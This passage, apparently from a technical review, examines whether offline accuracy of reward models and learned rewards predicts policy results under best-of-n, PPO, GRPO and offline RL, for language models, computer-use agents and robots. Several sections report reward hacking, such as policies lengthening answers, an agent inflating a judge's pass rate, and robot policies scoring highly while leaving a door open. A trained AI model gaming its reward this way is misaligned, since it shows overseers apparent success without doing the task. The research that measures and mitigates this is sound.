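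The results also depend on how Wen and colleagues made the reward models. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model noisier but doesn't teach it systematic mistakes, such as a bonus for length, which are easier for a policy to exploit. When they instead trained reward models on different amounts of the same data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results considerably less well than it did for reward models of different sizes. They suspect that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar, since a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation.

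### Changing the test set

Developers rarely test a reward model on exactly the prompts their policy will face. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the four other categories. Under PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts fell to 0.15, below the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another when PPO trains a single network on all of them. PPO results also became steadily harder to predict as GPT-4o paraphrased more of the test prompts, even when the meaning stayed the same. Paraphrasing had less effect on predictions for best-of-n.

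Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of answers was fixed, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, mostly in small test sets. When the number of noisy human comparisons was fixed, the benefit of extra answers per prompt shrank quickly for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

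Another obvious improvement is to test the reward model on answers from the model that the developers intend to optimize. If distribution shift is what makes offline scores misleading, such answers ought to predict best. They didn't do so consistently:

| Source of the test answers | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the model being optimized) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
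| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original benchmark, many models | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Resampling the answers changed the single-model figures by about 0.03 to 0.05, so some of these gaps are small by comparison. Still, the model's own answers ranked last for best-of-n and first for PPO. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the model being optimized may be unnecessary.

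The result complicates the distribution-shift explanation but doesn't refute it, because the test answers came from Llama 3 before optimization and the answers that cause trouble are the ones the model produces afterwards. Wen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by building test pairs from different bands of the gold ranking. For PPO, the most predictive pairs set a high-ranked answer against a middling one, as distribution shift would suggest, since training moves the policy towards high-ranked answers. But for best-of-n, they were pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to best-of-n optimizing less intensely, though with 1,280 draws it was already picking from about the top 0.1% of proxy scores.

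### RewardBench 2 and the wrong family of reward model

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of reward models, 113 in all. Most of the benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet had preference training. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen answers' average results on seven tasks.

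Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark under favorable conditions. They deliberately chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice made less difference. Sixteen draws is also a light search, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, compared with 6.2 for the 1,280 draws that Wen and colleagues used. The relationship might be weaker with a strong policy or a larger search.

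For PPO they trained policies with 17 of the reward models, always starting from the same Tulu model, which averages 54.1 on nine tasks. The results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
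| Llama-Instruct-based | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first group, the reward model's benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the PPO-trained policy performed. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model had the second-lowest benchmark score in the group, 55.5. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy at 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 from the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that any reasonably good reward model produces a policy that performs about equally well.

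Their reporting may exaggerate the flatness, because for each reward model they give the best checkpoint over a range of training settings. If a run improves and then deteriorates, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, the table shows the peak and omits the decline. Developers who can't measure true performance during training wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Most of that comes from a single reward model, one of those trained on flipped preferences, which scored 6.1 and produced a very poor policy. The correlation falls to 0.21 without that model, and to −0.72 without all three deliberately poor reward models. Across the same 14 remaining models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is +0.65.

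The negative figure comes from the Llama-based reward models and doesn't mean that accuracy hurts training. These models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results in the table, but they improved the PPO policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so even a small difference in lineage can accompany a large difference in outcome. Repeating the training with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

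This looks a lot like distribution shift. These three reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's own answers, so the problem must have come from something that best-of-16 doesn't test. But Malik and colleagues did not measure the reward models' accuracy on the trained policies' answers, and three reward models are too few to establish a mechanism. Switching to another benchmark wouldn't have helped, because RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from a model in the policy's own family, instead of downloading the top entry on a leaderboard.

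### Why best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO

Both Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found that offline accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO. Some of that follows from the limit on best-of-n, which can pick only from the base policy's own draws:

$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)$$

where π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of producing answer y and πₙ(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. With 16 draws, a one-in-a-million answer stays below 16 in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. PPO has no such ceiling, because each round of training starts from a policy that the previous round has already changed. An answer that was one in a million at the start can become the usual one.

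Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with log n under best-of-n sampling and roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on but eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

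In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Wen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty raised the Spearman correlation between reward-model accuracy and PPO results from 0.48 to 0.67, but lowered the chance that the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy.

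### Accurate rewards that barely distinguish answers

PPO can also do badly with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Malik and colleagues cite, found that the result of training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across a policy's answers to the same prompt.

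A policy choosing between two answers shows why. Suppose it picks the better answer with probability p, and a single number inside the network, θ, sets the log-odds of that choice. The slope that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

A reward model that scores the better of two answers 1 and the worse 0 has the same 100% pairwise accuracy as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50. But the second model gives a slope 100 times smaller, so the policy learns 100 times more slowly at the same learning rate. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

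Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but not a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched together on others, because the policy would still learn mainly from the prompts with well-spread scores. With a KL penalty, bunched scores also limit how strongly the final policy can favor the better answer. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp((r_good − r_bad)/β). At β = 0.05 and starting from even odds, the probability of the better answer rises to only 55% with the bunched scores, compared with almost 100% with the widely spaced ones.

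This failure differs from distribution shift because the reward model with bunched scores would be just as accurate on the trained policy's answers, and the policy never moves far enough from its starting point for new errors to matter. It is easy to check for offline by sampling several answers per prompt and measuring how much their scores vary.

### Newer attempts to predict training results

Pairwise accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly, so researchers have tried changing what the offline score measures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* modifies accuracy to account for how much each ranking mistake harms training, since some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. Across three model families, this modified accuracy usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

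*R-Align* (2026) reports a stronger result for reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average performance of the trained policies. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a score that also includes reasoning quality had a correlation of 0.95. The verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, so accuracy alone had little chance of showing a strong correlation.

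*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes one of the larger tests with reinforcement learning, which used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Both figures come from the same policies, so the difference came from the test questions. The result supports the idea that a benchmark should resemble the job the policy will do.

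Reward models' benchmark scores more often predict results well when no policy is trained. *ToolRM* (2025) compares scores on a benchmark for tool use, in which a language model calls outside software, with the results of using the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers. Across 11 reward models, the correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the model that wrote the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to predict both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks when the goal is to suit individual users.

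These strong results all favour a score or benchmark that the same paper introduces. They may still be right, but people who design a new measure make many choices and naturally publish the version that works. Independent tests on other reward models and policies would be more convincing than another high coefficient from a benchmark's designers.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models to choose one for a real training run. RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the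 policy achieved the best ArenaHard scores after correction for style.

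## Evidence from robots and computer-use agents

The language models in the experiments above write a single answer, but a robot takes hundreds of actions in a row, and an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing may take dozens. Each action changes what the policy sees next, so a small error in the reward can lead it into situations that the offline data hardly cover. Trials also take more resources, and the robot and agent studies below compare three or four rewards each, whereas Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models.

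### A correlation across finished training runs

The correlation based on the most data comes from CHORD, NVIDIA's method for robot hands, which Zhu and colleagues tested on 1,831 simulated tasks. For each moment of a human demonstration, they work out which forces and torques the person's contacts could exert on the object. The contact reward is highest when the robot's contacts could exert the same ones. Across the 1,831 finished runs, this reward had a Pearson correlation of about 0.80 with task success, and between 0.76 and 0.89 within each source dataset. They say this supports using the reward as "a useful training signal and proxy metric".

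The correlation between contact reward and success was measured after the policies had trained on the reward, so it isn't an offline correlation. In one respect, that makes it more informative. If policies often learned to match the contacts without moving the object properly, many runs would have a high contact reward but low success, and the correlation would be weak. But the full reward discouraged this because it also included a term for moving the object along the demonstrated path. Success meant staying within 15 cm and 40 degrees of that path, so the policies were optimizing something close to the task metric throughout training.

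The correlation is much weaker evidence that the contact reward causes success. With one run per task, nobody can separate the reward's effect from that of task difficulty (the pooling problem described earlier). Splitting the runs by dataset doesn't help, since each dataset contains both easy and hard tasks. If the contact reward is summed over the episode, episode length may also contribute to the correlation, because training episodes end when the object strays too far from its path.

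In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained policies on 60 tasks with three versions of the reward. The object-tracking score, which they call AUC, averaged 0.918 with the contact reward, 0.862 with a simpler reward for touching the same places as the human, and 0.774 with no contact reward, over three random seeds. The tasks and the other reward terms were the same each time, so task difficulty can't explain the differences, which are large compared with the variation between seeds.

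The simpler reward did tolerably well there, but poorly on a humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. Over 12 tasks on the humanoid, policies trained on the simpler reward succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the full contact reward, and they never succeeded on the four tasks with jointed objects. The places a human touched are apparently a poor guide for a hand with fewer fingers. Validating the simpler reward on the first robot would not have revealed this problem.

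### A judge that a computer-use agent learned to satisfy

For computer-use agents, task success is usually measured by a script that inspects the machine afterwards and checks, for example, whether a setting has changed. These scripts take a lot of work to write, and they break when the software changes. Many researchers therefore train agents on the verdicts of a judge, a model that classifies each attempt as a success or failure from screenshots.

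Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, compared four rewards in otherwise identical training: the rule itself, two existing judges (CUAJudge and OS-Themis), and their own judge, SeekJudge, which writes a text summary of the attempt and then examines individual screenshots. They used GRPO to train two starting models on tasks in Chrome, a presentation program and the operating system, and measured success by applying the rule to separate test tasks.

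The offline columns below come from 278 attempts with human labels. Precision is the share of attempts the judge accepted that succeeded, and F1 combines precision with the share of successes that the judge accepted. The last column is the rise in the judge's pass rate during training minus the rise in the rule's pass rate on the same attempts. It covers only one of the two starting models.

| Reward | Offline F1 | Offline precision | Test success | Rise the rule did not confirm |
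|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 74.2 | 68.6 | 29.8% | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 68.5 | 78.6 | 24.8% | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 59.8 | 71.3 | 24.1% | 2.9 points |
| Rule | – | – | 26.5% | 0 |

F1 ranks the three judges in the same order as test success, and so do F1 scores on two other benchmarks, but only SeekJudge's lead in test success is clear. CUAJudge and OS-Themis differ by almost 9 points in F1 but only 0.7 points in test success. Wan and colleagues put the standard error of a difference between two rewards at 1.15 points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be noise. The order of these two judges was reversed on one of the two starting models.

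The offline scores did not predict the last column. Over training, CUAJudge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points while the rule's rose by 5.1, so CUAJudge went from passing 7.4 points fewer attempts than the rule to passing 17.7 points more. It also had the highest precision of the three judges on all three offline benchmarks, so a developer worried about false successes would have chosen it. OS-Themis had the lowest F1 but the smallest unconfirmed rise.

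Wan and colleagues found that a version of CUAJudge became more likely to accept an attempt when it was shown more screenshots, a weakness that an agent could exploit. They included the decisive screenshot every time and varied the number of other screenshots from the same attempt. As that number grew, the additional acceptances lowered the judge's precision from 56% to 45%. They don't show that the trained agents exploited this.

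The rule also makes mistakes. On a public set of about 1,000 attempts, a different judge disagreed with the rule 71 times. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge in 48 of those cases, or about 5% of all attempts. If the rule errs at a similar rate in training, its errors could explain SeekJudge's 4.2 unconfirmed points but probably not CUAJudge's 25.

The rule is the task metric itself, so its correlation with that metric is perfect. Used as a reward, it produced the highest success on the training tasks, but on the test tasks it came 3.3 points, or 2.9 standard errors, behind SeekJudge. Even a correlation of 1 on the training tasks therefore didn't make it the best reward for new ones. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so the agents may have learned solutions that didn't carry over.

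The researchers also tested how much the calibration data matter. SeekJudge rates an attempt on several scales, and a small regression model turns the ratings into a score. They fitted one version of the model to the public benchmarks and another to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained base policy on the training tasks. On the presentation tasks, the first version led to 36.52% test success and the second to 38.84%, compared with 30.43% for the rule. Repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 2.3-point gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Neither version used attempts from the trained policy, so the comparison can't show whether recalibrating a judge as the policy changes would help.

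### Robots that train in simulation

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a policy raising its reward without doing the task. Their reward model learns from successful attempts how a scene should change over the next half-second, and scores the actual change by its direction and size. They compared it with Robo-Dopamine, an existing model that estimates how far a task has progressed. They used each reward in turn to train simulated arms from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door, with five seeds per task.

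Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded nearly every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. For the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues also examined the 20% of saved policies that scored highest on the reward used to train them. The Dream2Reward policies closed the door every time, but the Robo-Dopamine policies succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Robo-Dopamine therefore gave its highest scores to policies that almost always left the door open.

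An offline check might have caught this problem. On recordings of a real robot doing other tasks, Robo-Dopamine gave failed attempts a higher average reward than successful ones slightly more than half the time. But the two tests involve different robots and scenes, so they support only a loose connection between the results.

A bad learned reward can do harm even when the policy also receives the true one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, trained policies on 12 tasks from the MetaWorld simulator and 4 from ManiSkill. Every policy received the simulator's reward for success and an exploration bonus, and all but one group also received a learned reward. VIPER rewards video that a prediction model finds likely, Diffusion Reward uses a video model's uncertainty, and ReWiND estimates progress. DiTaR, the researchers' own method,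 rewards movements that fit the usual course of the task better than the preceding ones.

| Learned reward | Final success, MetaWorld | Final success, ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Three published reward models, VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND, were trained for this comparison on expert videos of the tasks themselves. VIPER and Diffusion Reward made the policies worse on both sets of tasks, while ReWiND improved them on one set and made them worse on the other.

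### Training on a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored data, without new attempts, so the policy usually stays closer to the data on which developers checked the reward. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common algorithm of this kind, shows how. It first estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of each recorded action and the value V(s) of the state in which the action took place. The policy then imitates the recorded actions with the weights

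$$w(s,a) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]\big)$$

where β controls how strongly the policy favours high-scoring actions. An action that never occurs in the data has no weight, but a rare one can still become a habit. Suppose that, with the block above the painted square, the operators lowered it 20 times for every time they held it there, and that β is 3. If the estimated long-run reward for holding is 0.5 higher, the policy will hold the block about 18% of the time, up from 5%. If it is 5 higher, the policy will hold the block almost every time. A lead of 0.05 per step adds up to 5 when the discount factor is 0.99 and the arm can keep holding indefinitely, so the hovering error from the first section could do damage here too.

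Zhang and colleagues tested three rewards on four real tabletop tasks. For each task, they combined 50 human demonstrations with 50 attempts by a policy that imitated those demonstrations. They scored every step with each reward and used the scores to train a network that steered the imitation policy, changing only the reward. Their offline measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure.

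| Reward | Offline ROC-AUC | Success in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 0.95 | 34.5% |
| Robometer | 0.93 | 28% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.41 | 22.5% |
| None (imitation only) | – | 17% |

The offline scores rank the three rewards in the same order as the success rates of the policies trained on them, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the gaps don't match, since a difference of 0.02 in ROC-AUC goes with 6.5 points of success and a difference of 0.52 with 5.5 points. Each reward's success rate is only 1.3 to 1.4 standard errors above the next row in the table. Dream2Reward's lead over plain imitation, about four standard errors, is the solid result.

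The ROC-AUC figures have a problem of their own. Of the 234 successes behind them, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from the policy. Take a reward that can distinguish a human operator's movements from the policy's but knows nothing else about success. It ranks every demonstration above every failure and does no better than chance on the policy's 34 successes, so its score is

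$$\frac{200 \times 1 + 34 \times 0.5}{234} \approx 0.93$$

which equals Robometer's. Nothing suggests that Robometer works this way. But a score of 0.93 on this dataset doesn't rule it out, and a reward like that would be of little use for telling the policy's good attempts from its bad ones.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a real robot arm, using IQL on 150 demonstrations of three tasks. Demonstrations include no failures, so for their offline tests they instead altered videos of experts and measured how the reward changed. Shuffling the frames should lower a good reward, while moving the camera or changing the light should not change it.

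| Reward | Frames shuffled locally | Camera shifted | Lighting changed | Success in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | −3.2% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 83.3% |
| ReWiND | +0.2% | 60.8% | 10.2% | 43.3% |
| Diffusion Reward | +0.1% | 32.3% | 21.0% | 26.7% |
| VIPER | −10.0% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 16.7% |

(The camera and lighting columns give the size of the change, whichever its direction.)

VIPER did best on the shuffling test and had the worst policy. The shuffling and camera tests both rank the three older rewards in exactly the reverse order of their policies. The lighting test ranks all four rewards in the same order as their policies, but this doesn't establish that lighting is the right thing to test. Li and colleagues used six alterations on these videos, and six random rankings of four rewards would include at least one perfect match about 23% of the time.

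There is stronger evidence that the choice of reward mattered, even though training stayed near the data. With the same demonstrations and training algorithm, the policy trained with DiTaR succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the one trained with ReWiND in 13, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Sometimes the choice of reward is unimportant. In the 2023 paper *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Anqi Li, Dipendra Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many of the datasets, offline reinforcement learning still produced good policies. A check of offline correlation with task success would have rejected the reversed rewards, including those that produced good policies.

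Their explanation involves both the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms are designed to be pessimistic about anything the dataset doesn't show, so they train the policy to stay within the data for as long as it can. If the recordings of a walking robot stop whenever it falls, the policy has to keep walking to stay within the data, and it learns to do so whatever the reward. This effect depends on good behaviour lasting longer than bad behaviour in the recordings, so a dataset in which bad behaviour continues just as long doesn't protect the policy from a wrong reward.

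Robo-Dopamine ranked successes and failures worse than chance, yet the policy it steered did slightly better than imitation alone (22.5% against 17%). The difference could be noise, or a network trained on mostly competent behaviour might help a little even with poor labels. In IQL, a reward of zero everywhere makes every weight equal 1, so the policy simply imitates the data. Li and colleagues compare only the four learned rewards on their real arm, without this baseline, so ReWiND's 43.3% could be better or worse than imitation alone.

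### An offline score for value functions

One offline score has a better record with real robots, though it doesn't evaluate rewards. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Alex Irpan, Kanishka Rao and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a way to choose among grasping policies without running each one on a robot. Each policy used a value function, a network that estimates how likely a grasp is to succeed after a given action, and chose the action with the highest estimate.

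One method for scoring value functions uses stored attempts with known outcomes. If an attempt succeeded, every action in it must have left success possible, so the method labels those actions as good. It leaves the actions in failed attempts unlabelled, since a failed attempt may contain many good actions and a single bad one. A value function scores well if its estimates for the actions labelled good are higher than its average over all actions. Across different datasets, this score predicted which policies would grasp best on real robots, including policies trained in simulation.

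Comparing grasping policies with stored data was easier than validating a learned reward, for two reasons. The reward was whether the grasp succeeded, so there was no proxy for a policy to exploit. The researchers also computed the score after training, on the network that chose the robot's actions. An offline check of a learned reward happens before a policy has been trained to maximize it, so the check can miss mistakes that training would later exploit. The grasping result shows that stored data can be enough to compare finished policies of one kind, but a developer has to train the policies first.

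### Few trials and few published failures

The strongest direct support for the offline check in robotics is still the correlation of 0.83 reported by Lee et al. But they compared versions of a single reward model, which probably make similar kinds of mistakes. Zhang et al. and Li et al. compared rewards that work in quite different ways, which is closer to the choice a developer faces, but each study included only a handful of rewards.

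A team would need about 800 trials per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 34.5% and 28% at the usual 5% significance level. That is four times as many as Zhang and colleagues ran. The extra trials would make the comparison between two rewards more reliable, but estimating how well an offline score predicts success takes many rewards, each with its own trained policy.

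In all four of the 2026 studies above, the researchers' own reward ranked first, but they also ran most of the competing rewards themselves and knew their own best. Unreported failures are a more serious gap. A team whose reward passes an offline check and then fails in training will usually fix the reward and publish the version that works, so published results can't show how often a good offline score is followed by a bad policy. Nearly all published failures, such as Robo-Dopamine on the microwave door or Diffusion Reward on MetaWorld, involve baselines in another team's paper.

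## Validation methods that account for the changed policy

An offline correlation is measured on the base policy's data, so a better check has to account for the trained policy. Developers can do this in several ways, each of which misses different problems.

| Method | What it provides | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old data | An estimate of the new policy's results from stored records | The probability of each record under both policies | Situations that are rare or absent in the data |
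| Retraining the reward with weights | A reward fitted to the current policy's behaviour | Extra computing, and the same probabilities | The same situations |
| Labelling new rollouts | The current policy's real success | Human or robot time at every checkpoint | Rare failures, and changes after the last checkpoint |
| Measuring the distance between rewards | The learned reward's disagreement with a trusted one | A trusted reward to compare with | Transitions missing from the comparison data |
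| Pilot run or deliberate search | Examples of failures that optimization can reach | A training run, or labels for top-scoring outputs | Optimization stronger than the test applied |

### Reweighting old data

Multiplying and dividing each term of a policy's return by the base policy's occupancy measure turns the return into an average over the old data:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,R(s,a),\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

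Importance weighting multiplies each offline record by the ratio of how often the trained policy and the base policy visit that state. For the block-placing arm, a record of the block held above the square gets a weight of 80, because the trained policy spends 80% of its time there and the base policy 1%. A record of the block at rest in the square gets a weight of 0. The reweighted task return is 0, which matches the trained policy's true result without running the arm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same identity to train a policy against the worst true reward that a given offline correlation allows.

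The drawback is noise. When a few records carry most of the weight, the average depends on those few. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give a similarly precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

The weights average 1 under the base policy, so their sum is about n and the sum of their squares is about n times the mean squared weight. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the weights, which equals the mean squared weight minus 1. The effective sample size is therefore about n/(1 + χ²). For the arm, χ² is about 63, so 10,000 independent records provide as much information as about 156 equally weighted ones. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the same divergence during training to keep a policy near its base.

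In the three-state example with the rare state C, if the policy stays in C, each record of C gets a weight of 1,000 and every other record gets a weight of 0. The divergence is 0.001 × 1,000² − 1 = 999, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of 10, which is roughly the number of them that show C.

In best-of-n sampling, an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the base policy's answers gets the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. The mean square of this weight is n²/(2n − 1), and dividing the number of stored answers by it gives the effective sample size. So 10,000 stored answers have an effective sample size of about 1,200 for best-of-16, but only about 16 for best-of-1,280.

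Reweighting is harder for long episodes. Developers seldom know the occupancy measures, so they often multiply the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at each step. If the mean squared ratio is 1.05 at every step and the steps are independent, the mean squared product over 100 steps is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 132, and 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 76. At 1.1 per step, the effective sample size is less than one. Data from human operators add another problem, because nobody knows how likely a person was to choose a given action.

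Reweighting can't correct for situations that the data don't contain. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their training method, but it covers only policies that avoid such situations. Exact weights can at least reveal the problem, because if they average 0.5 over a large dataset instead of 1, the new policy probably spends about half its time in situations that the data omit.

### Retraining the reward as the policy moves

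Developers can also use the weights to correct the reward itself. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons from the starting policy may never fix a reward model for later policies.

Suppose answers improve with length up to 100 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can represent only a fixed bonus or penalty per word. If nearly all of the starting policy's answers are under 100 words, people almost always prefer the longer of two answers, and the best fit is a bonus. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same policy would not change that. Training then pushes the answers past 100 words, where the best fit would be a penalty.

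In general, let θ° be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's answers, and θ* those with the lowest loss on the current policy's answers. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

where the loss is measured on the current policy π. More data from the starting policy bring the fitted model closer to θ°, and θ° usually equals θ* only at the first training step. The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches human judgement everywhere. A perfectly flexible model would escape it in principle, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and unlimited data would eventually include them all. With the amounts of data that developers really have, that is little comfort.

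Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons and weight each one by how much likelier its two answers have become:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(a_j^{+})-R_\theta(a_j^{-})\big),\qquad w_j=\frac{\pi(a_j^{+})\,\pi(a_j^{-})}{\pi_0(a_j^{+})\,\pi_0(a_j^{-})}$$

Here a⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, a⁻ the other one, π₀ the starting policy, and σ the logistic function. The annotator's probability of preferring a⁺ is the same under both policies, so it cancels from the weight and the method needs no new labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the weighted fit exceeds the best possible loss by no more than

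$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where W is the largest weight, C the largest loss on one comparison, and ℜ_N the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily reward models of this type can fit random noise. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows, so the weighted fit avoids the problem with θ°. But it is proportional to W. To keep the second term constant when W doubles, N has to quadruple.

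For language models, W can be very large. If the new policy makes every token in two 106-token answers 1.1 times as likely as before, the weight for that pair is 1.1²¹², or about 600 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces 600 million to 1.02. They acknowledge that this reintroduces some bias. The error bound above applies only to the original weights.

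In each round of their experiments, they fitted the reward model, trained the policy on 100,000 samples, and recomputed the weights. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the network that predicts expected reward. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold reward model. The standard method is PPO, or GRPO for the largest model.

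| Task and model | Starting policy | Standard training | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

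The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected version. The other rows are single runs, so the chatbot gains of about 3 points could be noise. The summarization gains are too large and consistent to be noise. With GPT-4.1 nano replacing the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra computation raised training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

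It is much less clear that the weights cause the improvement. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without retraining the reward model. In another set of runs, raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 in steps moved the win rate between 70.0% and 74.3% with no consistent trend. No comparison includes a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show what the weighting adds.

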